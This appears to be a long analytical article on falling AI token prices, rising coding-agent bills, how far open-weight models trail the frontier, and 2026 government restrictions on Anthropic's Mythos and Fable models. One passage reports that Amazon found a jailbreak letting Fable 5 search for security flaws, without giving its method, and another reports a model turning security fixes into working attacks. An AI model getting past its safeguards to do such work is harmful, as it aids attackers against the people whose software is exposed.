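|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest tokens at a fixed score | $0.11 to $11 |
| WeirdML | Cheapest cost per coding task at a fixed score | about $1.60 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | about $8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Cost of a benchmark run, best-value models | $21 |
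| Zhu | List prices of all models at equal ability | $60 |
| Du | Token prices within a tier | $53 to $82 |

Much of the gap between Zhu's estimate and the higher ones comes from the choice of models. An average over everything on sale includes many models that no well-informed buyer would choose, because another is both better and cheaper. When Gundlach and colleagues put such models back into their SWE-bench Verified data, their estimate of the price decline fell from 4.7-fold to 1.6-fold a year, almost the same as Zhu's 1.7-fold. The estimate also depends on how much weight popular models get. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found a decline of about sevenfold a year with equal weights and about 22-fold when models were weighted by use, though both figures have wide margins of error.

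This doesn't explain the whole gap, because Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above each of two fixed levels of ability and found declines of only 37% and 57% a year. Several models had already passed both levels when the period began, so the steep early drop that Roodman and Bye describe may have been over. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's ability scale show signs of possible contamination, and removing them lowers the main estimate from 40% a year to 29%.

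Zhu also found no proven decline in the cost per completed task. But that calculation uses token counts only from the summer of 2026 and covers only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data. Zhu points out that it therefore cannot test the 13-fold figure.

The estimates of five- to 13-fold are the better guide for a developer who can switch models freely, because they track the cheapest model at a fixed score. A company that is tied to one supplier, or that needs months to approve a new model, may see a price fall closer to Zhu's figure. In the SWE-bench Verified example, the price of reaching a recent milestone fell much faster than either, but that example comes from four models on one heavily contaminated test.

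### Chips, algorithms and competition

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes falling prices to a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues argued in an earlier LessWrong post that competition can lower prices only to the cost of providing the service, while technical progress can keep lowering that cost.

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to separate the effect of better technology from the effect of competition on profit margins. Any company with suitable hardware can host an open-weight model, so a host that charges far more than its costs should lose customers to another. The lowest price for such a model should therefore be close to what it costs to run, and the decline in that price should mostly reflect better technology. The extra decline when closed models are included is an estimate of the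 effect of competition.

To estimate algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues remove the effect of cheaper hardware from the fall in price. They assume that the same computing performance becomes 30% cheaper each year, which divides the price by 1/0.7, or 1.43. The table shows the calculation using their published rates.

| Factor by which the price falls each year | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
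| All best-value models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (first row divided by second) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms (second row divided by hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Better algorithms cut the price by an estimated factor of about three a year on both tests, while the effect of competition varies widely. SWE-bench Verified has too few open-weight results to repeat the calculation for coding.

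"Algorithms" here covers every improvement other than better hardware or lower profit margins. One is distillation, in which a company trains a small model on the output of a large one. Another is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into parts and runs only some of them for each token. DeepSeek's version used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which Du counts as an 18-fold reduction in computation per token. The category also includes better software for handling many requests at once.

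The threefold estimate depends heavily on the method. In earlier work with a different benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues estimated three- to fourfold a year for open-weight models using one method and about 12-fold using another. A host may also charge more for faster service, so even the lowest price only approximates cost.

The hardware figure may be too low as well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, a rate that would barely change the result. But raw computing speed understates how much new chips help with inference, where memory and connections between chips often limit speed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. If hardware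 had improved that much during the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, algorithms would account for less than a twofold annual gain. The periods differ, so this shows only that the threefold estimate for algorithms could be too high.

Du attributes the entire fall in costs to software and design and none of it to hardware, which is hard to reconcile with the measured improvement in chips. Du's evidence on competition is more useful. In a statistical test on the price data, the clearest change of trend comes in May 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month at $5 per million input tokens, a sixth of GPT-4's original price. Also that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its V2 model for $0.14. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini followed at $0.15. The exact date of the break is uncertain because only 16 prices come from before it, but three such launches in quick succession make a price war plausible.

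### Do prices reflect costs?

Some of the price decline might come from subsidies, because investors have let AI companies lose money. Nils H. Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, suspected that the price curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses. Roodman and Bye's figures can't show whether he is right, because they measure what buyers pay.

A subsidy makes prices fall faster only if it grows as a share of cost. If a company always sells at half its cost, its prices and costs fall at the same rate. If prices instead matched costs at the start of a three-year period and covered only a tenth of them by the end, the subsidy would explain a 2.2-fold fall each year. For prices to fall 13-fold a year, costs would still have to fall sixfold a year. Subsidies could therefore account for a good part of the decline, but they would have to become enormous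 to explain most of it over several years.

Profit margins have a similar effect. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before rivals catch up. The first price is then well above cost, and the steep early decline exaggerates how quickly the technology is improving. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI was charging $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1 when DeepSeek released R1, also a reasoning model, at $0.55. Du concludes that the higher price reflected market power, since no company could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. But that assumes DeepSeek made a profit at this price. R1 may also have been cheaper to run, so the 96% difference can't all be attributed to OpenAI's margin.

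List prices leave out discounts for cached text, for work that can wait and for large contracts. Zhu notes that if these discounts grew between 2025 and 2026, customers' actual prices fell faster than the index suggests. Enterprise contracts are largely secret, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the discounts grew.

A developer choosing a model this month can go by its price, even if that is below the cost of running the model, but the cost matters more for forecasting prices several years ahead. The best available estimate of how fast the cost falls is the open-weight rate of about 4.6-fold a year, though it comes from science and mathematics tests and the data end in November 2025.

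### Almost the same score at a thirteenth of the cost

By September 2026, the cheapest models scored almost as high as the best one on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% at an average cost of $1.29 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% at $0.10. Opus 5 was about 13 times as expensive because it used about 1.4 times as many tokens per task and cost about nine times as much per token.

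Running all 500 tasks would cost $645 with Opus 5 and $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 5 solves three more tasks for the extra $595, or about $200 per additional task. If a programmer costs $60 an hour, Opus 5 is worth its price on these figures only if a failed task wastes more than three hours of the programmer's time.

We can infer little about harder work from this comparison, because the test is saturated. METR (2026) notes that testers sometimes limit agents' spending to avoid this problem. Saturation hides the difference in success rates that a buyer needs to know. Suppose that on harder tasks, at the same prices, the expensive model solved 60% and the cheap one 50%. Each extra success would then cost $12, and the expensive model would be the better choice if a failure wasted more than 12 minutes.

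Cheap models may also do better on benchmarks than on other work. Denain observes that distilled models tend to score disproportionately well on tests and be more brittle overall. Leaked answers may also have raised scores on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 of its tasks that would take a person more than an hour, while Opus 5 solved about 41. DeepSeek's model may be better at long repairs, or it may have seen more of the answers, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. A team considering a switch would learn more by running both models on a few dozen of its own past tasks.

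### Does longer reasoning leave a lasting cost?

Denain's article for Epoch AI presents and replies to the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that recent progress in AI carries a cost that users pay with every use. Ord's first claim is that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them make good use of longer reasoning. A company pays for training once and can spread the expense over all its users, but each new task needs its own reasoning, so the gains raise the cost per use.

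Ord also claims that reinforcement learning improves models little for the computing power it uses. He relies on two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. In one, a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for training raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. Matching the first gain through training alone would therefore take two such increases, or 10,000 times the computing power. If companies can't afford that, most further improvement has to come from longer and more expensive answers.

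Denain agrees that a model often needs many steps to solve a hard new task, and that the first users may pay a great deal, but he doubts that the cost stays high. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 matched that score in December with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Denain puts the general trend very roughly at five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

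He also considers the 10,000-fold figure weak. OpenAI's charts have no numbers on the axes for computing power, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a handful of points. In a separate study of reinforcement learning, one training method improved scores more than twice as much as another for the same increase in computing power. That study shows that the slope can change, but it used much less computing power than o1 did, so it doesn't establish the slope for today's largest models.

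Evidence from coding supports Denain more than Ord. Gundlach and colleagues measured how quickly scores improved with and without an adjustment for the cost of running the benchmark. Among the best-value models, the adjustment cut the rate of progress by almost half on GPQA Diamond but by only about a fifth on SWE-bench Verified, so most of the progress in coding did not depend on spending more per task. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved coding and mathematics without directly raising the cost of inference, which is close to the opposite of Ord's first claim. However, the SWE-bench Verified result again relies on 13 data points.

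Redwood Research divided the average cost of a successful AI attempt at METR's tasks by what a person would cost for the same task. This ratio, measured at each leading model's 50% time horizon, did not increase from one model to the next. Longer tasks cost more to do with AI, but they also cost more when people do them. Even when the analysis limited AI spending to 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

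The ratio leaves out failed attempts. Counting them would roughly double the cost of each solved task at a 50% success rate. AI would still be far cheaper than a person under the 1/32 limit, before adding the time spent checking its work.

Denain himself expects that models below some size will never be good general agents, however well companies distil them, so the price decline could slow. A falling price for last year's tasks also doesn't lower the bill of a developer who moves on to harder tasks with each new model.

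## Why do coding bills rise while prices fall?

Coding bills rise because token use is growing faster than prices are falling. If the price per token falls to a fifth and the number of tokens rises tenfold, the bill doubles. Buyers keep moving to the newest models, which cost far more than older ones, and agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots. People also use the tools for more work as they become cheaper and better.

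Suppose a firm buys 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million, which costs $1,000. A year later the price is $2 per million and the firm uses a billion tokens a month, so it pays $2,000. If each task now takes five times as many tokens, the cost per task hasn't changed and the firm is doing twice as many tasks. If the firm does the same number of tasks with ten times as many tokens each, every task costs twice as much, and the firm gains only if the results are better.

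### The price of the newest models

Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD, argues in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (2026) that the price of old abilities collapses while the price of the newest ones "resets". He points out that OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in late 2021, and three years later equally good models cost six cents. Yet OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, also launched at $60.

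But $60 was o1's output price. Its input price was only $15, and agents mostly use input tokens. The last column of the table shows what the ten-step job described earlier would cost at each model's list prices, with 550,000 input tokens, 10,000 output tokens and no caching. It compares only prices, since GPT-3 could not have done such a job.

| Model | Date | Input, per million | Output, per million | Price of 560,000 tokens |
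|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | late 2021 | $60 | $60 | $33.60 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $17.10 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | $2.90 |
| o1 | December 2024 | $15 | $60 | $8.85 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $4.80 |

On this measure, the price of the newest models fell sevenfold in five years, or about a third a year, so Watkins overstates his case. But this decline is slow compared with the thousandfold fall in the price of GPT-3's level of ability, and new models sometimes cost more. GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, while GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40.

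Buyers who can accept an older level of ability pay much less. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens when GPT-5.5 cost $30. Epoch AI rates Kimi K2.6 close to GPT-5, which came out about eight months before GPT-5.5.

### More tokens per task, and more tasks

Agents use tokens quickly because they resend their whole history at every step. In March, the research firm Gartner (2026) estimated that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. For coding, Watkins cites a study of eight frontier models in which agents used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as an equivalent chat request. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that the inference cost of a typical agent workflow would rise more than fivefold through 2028, even as tokens get cheaper.

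People also give agents more to do. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of tokens a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, use doubled to $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so these figures measure use better than cost. The researchers seem to value the agents, since the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep them for three months.

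Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers started using a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer each month, or $2.5 million to $10 million a month in total. Some of that use may have been wasteful, because Uber had rewarded staff for using more tokens, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. Uber later capped spending.

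### From subscriptions to metered charging

A flat subscription works for a tool that suggests a few lines at a time, because the cost of serving each user doesn't vary much. But if a customer pays $20 a month for an agent and runs tasks that cost the provider $5 each, the provider loses money on every task after the fourth. GitHub, which sells the Copilot agent, signalled in April 2026 that it would move from flat fees to charging by use. It cited rising costs, according to ITPro. Many other vendors have made the same change.

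Metered charging shifts the risk of an expensive task from the vendor to the customer. The study Watkins cites found that the same task could take 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another. At that ratio, a task that costs $1 in one run could cost $30 in another. The study also found that models' estimates of their own token use were too low.

In a SlashData survey of 2,063 developers in the third quarter of 2026, 34% said they limit how much they let agents do alone because the cost is hard to estimate beforehand, ITmedia reports. Only 7% said nothing limited them. If a different tool were cheaper or more predictable, 15% would move most of their work to it within six months. IDC (2026) surveyed more than 1,400 IT leaders in May and found that difficulty budgeting for token-based prices was the largest barrier to assessing vendors' offers.

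Fixed allowances can interrupt work. In a BairesDev survey of nearly 1,200 developers, 79% had reached a usage limit mid-task in the past three months, according to TechRadar's *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI*.

### Will AI cost more than the developer?

Gartner (2026) forecast in June that AI coding costs would pass the average developer's salary by 2028. It expects light users to use AI more and AI companies to raise prices to recover their investments. It published no calculation with the forecast.

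Gartner's forecast assumes a low salary, a global average of $2,000 a month. A US programmer who earns $60 an hour makes about $10,000 a month. Slashdot's *Developer AI Token Costs Could Exceed Their Salaries in Two Years* (2026) reports that Gartner analyst Nitish Tyagi gave InfoWorld the $2,000 figure and said the goal was "to alarm the industry".

Most firms spend far less than either amount. In Gartner's own survey, 23% of technology leaders spent $200 to $500 per developer a month, and 6% of organisations spent more than $2,000, according to Computer Weekly's *Gartner*. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, which Futurism quotes, gives an average of $150 to $250 a month. The table shows how fast spending would have to grow from mid-2026 to reach each amount. The lower figure in each range assumes spending reaches it at the end of 2028, and the higher figure assumes spending reaches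 it at the start of that year.

| Monthly spending in mid-2026 | Yearly growth to reach $2,000 | Yearly growth to reach $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.5- to 4.6-fold | 4.8- to 14-fold |
| $500 | 1.7- to 2.5-fold | 3.3- to 7.4-fold |

Epoch AI estimates that worldwide token use has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, total spending would grow sixfold if average prices fell by 40% a year, as in Zhu's index, and would double if they fell by 80%. Spending per developer would grow more slowly, because some of the extra tokens go to new users. Average spending of $2,000 per developer by the end of 2028 is therefore plausible, but $10,000 would take exceptional growth.

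Gartner's assumption that prices will rise is doubtful. The price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June to 99 cents in early September, according to an index cited by ITPro. Gartner itself predicted in March that running a model with a trillion parameters would cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, though it expects providers to keep part of the saving.

Some heavy users have already passed the threshold. An engineer at a financial technology company told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that some developers there spend $500 a day on Claude Code, slightly more than eight hours' pay at $60 an hour. A developer at a games studio told the same newsletter that $200 a month was too much for their employer. In Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), an Nvidia vice president said his team's computing costs far exceed its staff costs. This is weaker evidence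 because he runs deep-learning research, so the computing may include much besides coding agents.

### What a merged change costs

A large bill may still be good value, so a firm needs to compare it with the work it gets. One measure is the cost per merged pull request, which divides all spending on AI-written changes, including failed attempts and people's time, by the number of changes that maintainers merge. If attempts are independent,

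cost per merged change = d + (c + r) / p

where d is the cost of describing the task, c the token cost of an attempt, r the cost of reviewing it and p the share of attempts that succeed.

In an invented example, a programmer earns $60 an hour and spends 10 minutes describing a code change to an AI model and 20 minutes reviewing each attempt. Tokens cost $5 per attempt, and half the attempts succeed. Writing the change by hand would take two hours, plus 15 minutes for a colleague's review.

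| Case | Cost per merged change |
|---|---|
| Agent, as described | $60 |
| Tokens cost 90% less | $51 |
| Tokens cost ten times as much | $150 |
| Each review takes an hour | $140 |
| One attempt in five succeeds | $135 |
| Four attempts in five succeed | $41 |
| Programmer writes it by hand | $135 |

A 90% cut in token prices saves only 15%, because most of the cost is the programmer's time. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% saves twice as much. The formula underestimates the agent's cost if some tasks fail every time, because retrying them achieves nothing. If the programmer allows one attempt and writes the change by hand when it fails, the average cost is $102.50, and the agent saves money only if it succeeds more than 26% of the time.

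At the company that set out to double its pull requests, the average developer merged about 44 a month by April 2026. At Claude Code's average bill of $150 to $250 a month, each would cost roughly $3 to $6 in tokens. But He and colleagues estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46, so only about 14 of the 44 were extra, at $11 to $18 each. If the bill were $2,000 a month, each extra pull request would cost over $140 in tokens alone. The company's real bill may have been quite different. Pull requests also vary in size and value, so a firm that rewards a low cost per pull request may get smaller ones.

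### When the expensive model is cheaper

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while an expensive one costs $5 and succeeds 60% of the time. Counting only tokens, each success costs an average of $1.25 with the cheap model and $8.33 with the expensive one. Adding $20 of human review per attempt raises those averages to $51.25 and $41.67. If review costs $1 a minute, the expensive model costs less per success whenever checking an attempt takes more than eight and a half minutes. The cheap model costs less if automatic tests can do the checking.

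A more expensive model can also use fewer tokens by finishing in fewer steps. In the earlier example, a twenty-step job cost $22 without caching. A model that charged twice as much per token but needed only ten steps would cost $12. Caching narrows the difference to $1, with the twenty-step job costing $4.90 and the ten-step job $3.90.

In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike argues that the most expensive tokens are often worth their price in coding, and advises sending less text at each turn and making code bases easier for agents to navigate. Gartner recommends giving small tasks to small models and sending only the hard ones to larger models. A higher price doesn't guarantee better work, though. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Claude Fable 5.2 but scored higher on ProgramBench.

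### Could a shortage of computing power raise prices?

Prices could stop falling if demand outgrows the supply of chips. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI) that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The estimate is for requests in which the model has about 262,000 tokens of history in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year").

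Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Much of the gain came from replacing Nvidia's H200 chip with the GB300, which Epoch AI estimates can do eight times as much agent work. The next step, to the VR200, should bring only a 2.2-fold gain. These figures are theoretical capacities, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half of what the index predicted.

If token use is growing tenfold a year, it is outpacing the 4.6-fold growth in capacity. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6. The lowest figure is for the longest inputs. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Demand from long coding jobs could therefore exceed supply, although the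 demand estimates are very rough.

More efficient models could close the gap. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a 4.6-fold rise in capacity would support about 14 times as much work at that level. These savings wouldn't help buyers who insist on the largest models, so Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of those models while everyday users move to smaller ones. Anthropic has already reduced users' quotas at peak hours.

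## Who gets the strongest models first, and how long do others wait?

People who rely on open-weight models wait about three to eight months for one that matches the best closed model, and those who run models on a single graphics card wait up to about a year. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 50 organisations. The public got access to a comparable model in June, lost it three days later and regained it on July 1. By December, anyone could pay to use the newest models for coding, but only vetted organisations could use their full cybersecurity and biology capabilities.

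### How far behind are open-weight models?

In October 2025, Epoch AI used its capabilities index to measure how long open-weight models took to match the scores of the best models of any kind. From January 2023 to October 2025, the lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for several weeks in 2024.

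Epoch AI updated the estimate in May 2026 with a day-by-day method. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which that model would have been level with the best model in existence. The average lag was four months. This standard is generous, because an open-weight model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of many recalculations of the scores from random samples of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

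Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on April 20, 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on November 18, 2025, so by the stricter standard Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released. The lag grows each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

The gap in points also suggests a longer wait. It averaged eight points in early 2026. On Epoch AI's trend, the best score rises by 14 points a year, so eight points is about seven months of progress. Six or seven months is therefore a fairer estimate of the wait in that period than four, unless a user only needs a model that nearly matches the best score.

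Several other organisations have measured the lag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses its own set of benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results on cybersecurity and on reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly. The newest figures are from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on December 3, 2026. The table lists the estimates roughly in order of date.

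| Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Best available in September | visual reasoning | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Amazon Ergo | general | about 6 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | about 3 | Raschka |

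These estimates use different tests, so they can't show whether the lag shrank during the year. AISI does have a consistent series for cybersecurity, where the lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The best open-weight model can score well below the best closed one even when the lag between them is short. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June 2026 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the closed Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. When a closed model jumps ahead like this, the lag stays the same at first and grows only as time passes without an open-weight model matching the new score.

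### Running a model on one graphics card

The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has. In August 2025, Epoch AI looked only at models that fit on a single gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. That card cost under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model of about 40 billion parameters if each parameter is compressed to about half a byte. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

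The best models that fit on such a card were 6.3 months behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index and just over seven months behind on two multiple-choice exams. They were 12.4 months behind on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, which may be why the lag is longest when people judge the answers.

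The wait is probably longer still for coding agents. Epoch AI's calculation leaves room for 8,000 tokens of text, which take up about 6.6 gigabytes. The ten-step coding job described earlier ends with a prompt of 100,000 tokens, which at the same rate would need over 80 gigabytes, more than twice the card's memory. Some techniques reduce this requirement, but the estimate of six to 12 months fits short questions better than long coding jobs.

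### Why the wait may be longer in practice

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even its figures for large open-weight models may be too low. These models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Companies also hold back some of their strongest closed models, so the best existing model may be stronger than the best one with a score.

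The lag may also depend on the length of the task. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking exercises but almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and it draws no conclusions about other abilities. If programming follows the same pattern, the lag would be longest on the big jobs where a coding agent saves the most time.

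Assessments of Kimi K3 also suggest a lag of several months. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, found that it matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026 in coding sessions, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek*. Ball works for a competitor, but his estimate is close to Zvi's. Waiting for an open-weight model doesn't always save much money, either. Kimi K3 uses so many tokens that it cost $0.94 per task on average, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

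A lag of six months does less harm if the older model is good enough for the job. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a programmer limited to open-weight models could do much more in late 2026 than in early 2025, even if the lag had not changed.

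### From Mythos Preview to GPT-5.6

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 initial partners in early April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme in which partners use the model to find and fix security flaws in important software. The White House then asked Anthropic not to expand access, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. On June 2, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

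In that announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other company that had. A week later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same model as the restricted Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. The public had waited about two months for a model in the same class as Mythos Preview.

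According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US government issued an export-control directive on June 12 that barred non-US citizens from using either model. It reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that let Fable 5 search for security flaws. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, explains that the ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens among its users, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

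In late June, the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the directive. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

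OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a shorter restricted period. On June 26, OpenAI offered it to a "small group of trusted partners" and delayed the wider release at the government's request. Ordinary customers probably waited three weeks or less. On July 17, The Decoder cited Artificial Analysis' average cost per task for GPT-5.6 Sol and compared it with models that anyone could buy. This suggests that GPT-5.6 was on general sale by then, but it isn't proof, because testing firms sometimes get models early.

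Most Fable 5 users had used the model for only three days when it disappeared, so they could fall back on what they had used the week before. For Anthropic's customers, that was Claude Opus 4.8, which had been the company's best public model until June 9 and was not covered by the directive. How much they lost depended on the work. Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance-style jobs, about twice as many as Opus 4.8. Of the two coding benchmarks compared earlier, Fable 5 led by a wide margin on one and a small margin on the other. Users who wanted a model that no government order could switch off could use GLM-5.2, which performed at roughly the level of GPT-5.4.

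### Reasons for restricting a model

A model that is good at finding security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Project Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Giving these organisations the model first lets them repair their software before attackers have anything as good.

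Restricting access to the strongest models can only delay their spread. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. AISI therefore describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, monitor its users or stop them from removing the safeguards. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its graphics-card study that any new ability will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.

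Early access to Mythos protects people only once the repaired software is on their machines, so its benefit depends on how fast defenders use the extra time. Anthropic writes that checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The fixes were already public, so attackers would not need the newest model to find the flaws.

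Anthropic restricts the Mythos models partly because their ability in biology could help someone make dangerous weapons. The Trump administration also worried about misuse by military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The White House's request in the spring was also motivated by a concern about priority of access rather than safety. It feared that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve both more customers and the government.

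### Objections to how the government did it

Transformer's Shakeel Hashim agrees that companies should not decide alone who gets models with such abilities, but he objects that the White House was making up the rules as it went. When the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos Preview, it had no specific legal authority to block a release and no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but it would have risked worsening its relationship with the government. Ball, who had earlier advised the Trump administration on AI, called this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

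The June directive had legal force, but the lack of a threshold was still a problem. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers no more help than other public models did. If so, the government took one model off the market and left others that were equally useful to attackers. OpenAI complied with the request to delay GPT-5.6 but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Both companies asked for consistent rules.

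An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework in which developers can offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. But the framework does not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Developers cannot monitor or withdraw those models once they are released.

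Another complaint is that early access went to chosen firms. A reader who commented on Transformer's article asked whether it was fair that only a handful of US technology and finance institutions had Mythos, and concluded that the real problem was legitimacy. Some later decisions support the complaint. US organisations got Mythos 5 back before anyone else, and Anthropic planned to develop its standards for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, at least two of which make competing models. But the partners added in June included non-profits and companies in power, water and healthcare, and Anthropic chose them using a reasonable criterion based on security. Even so, the partners also got a stronger coding model months before their competitors.

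Customers abroad worried that Washington could cut off their access. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needs its own AI.

### Is access widening or narrowing?

Models as capable as last year's are clearly becoming easier to get. When GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch index in August 2025, people had to buy access from OpenAI to use a model that good. By April 2026, anyone with enough hardware could download Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored slightly higher, and keep using it whatever the company or any government later decided. Prices for that level of ability have also fallen several-fold.

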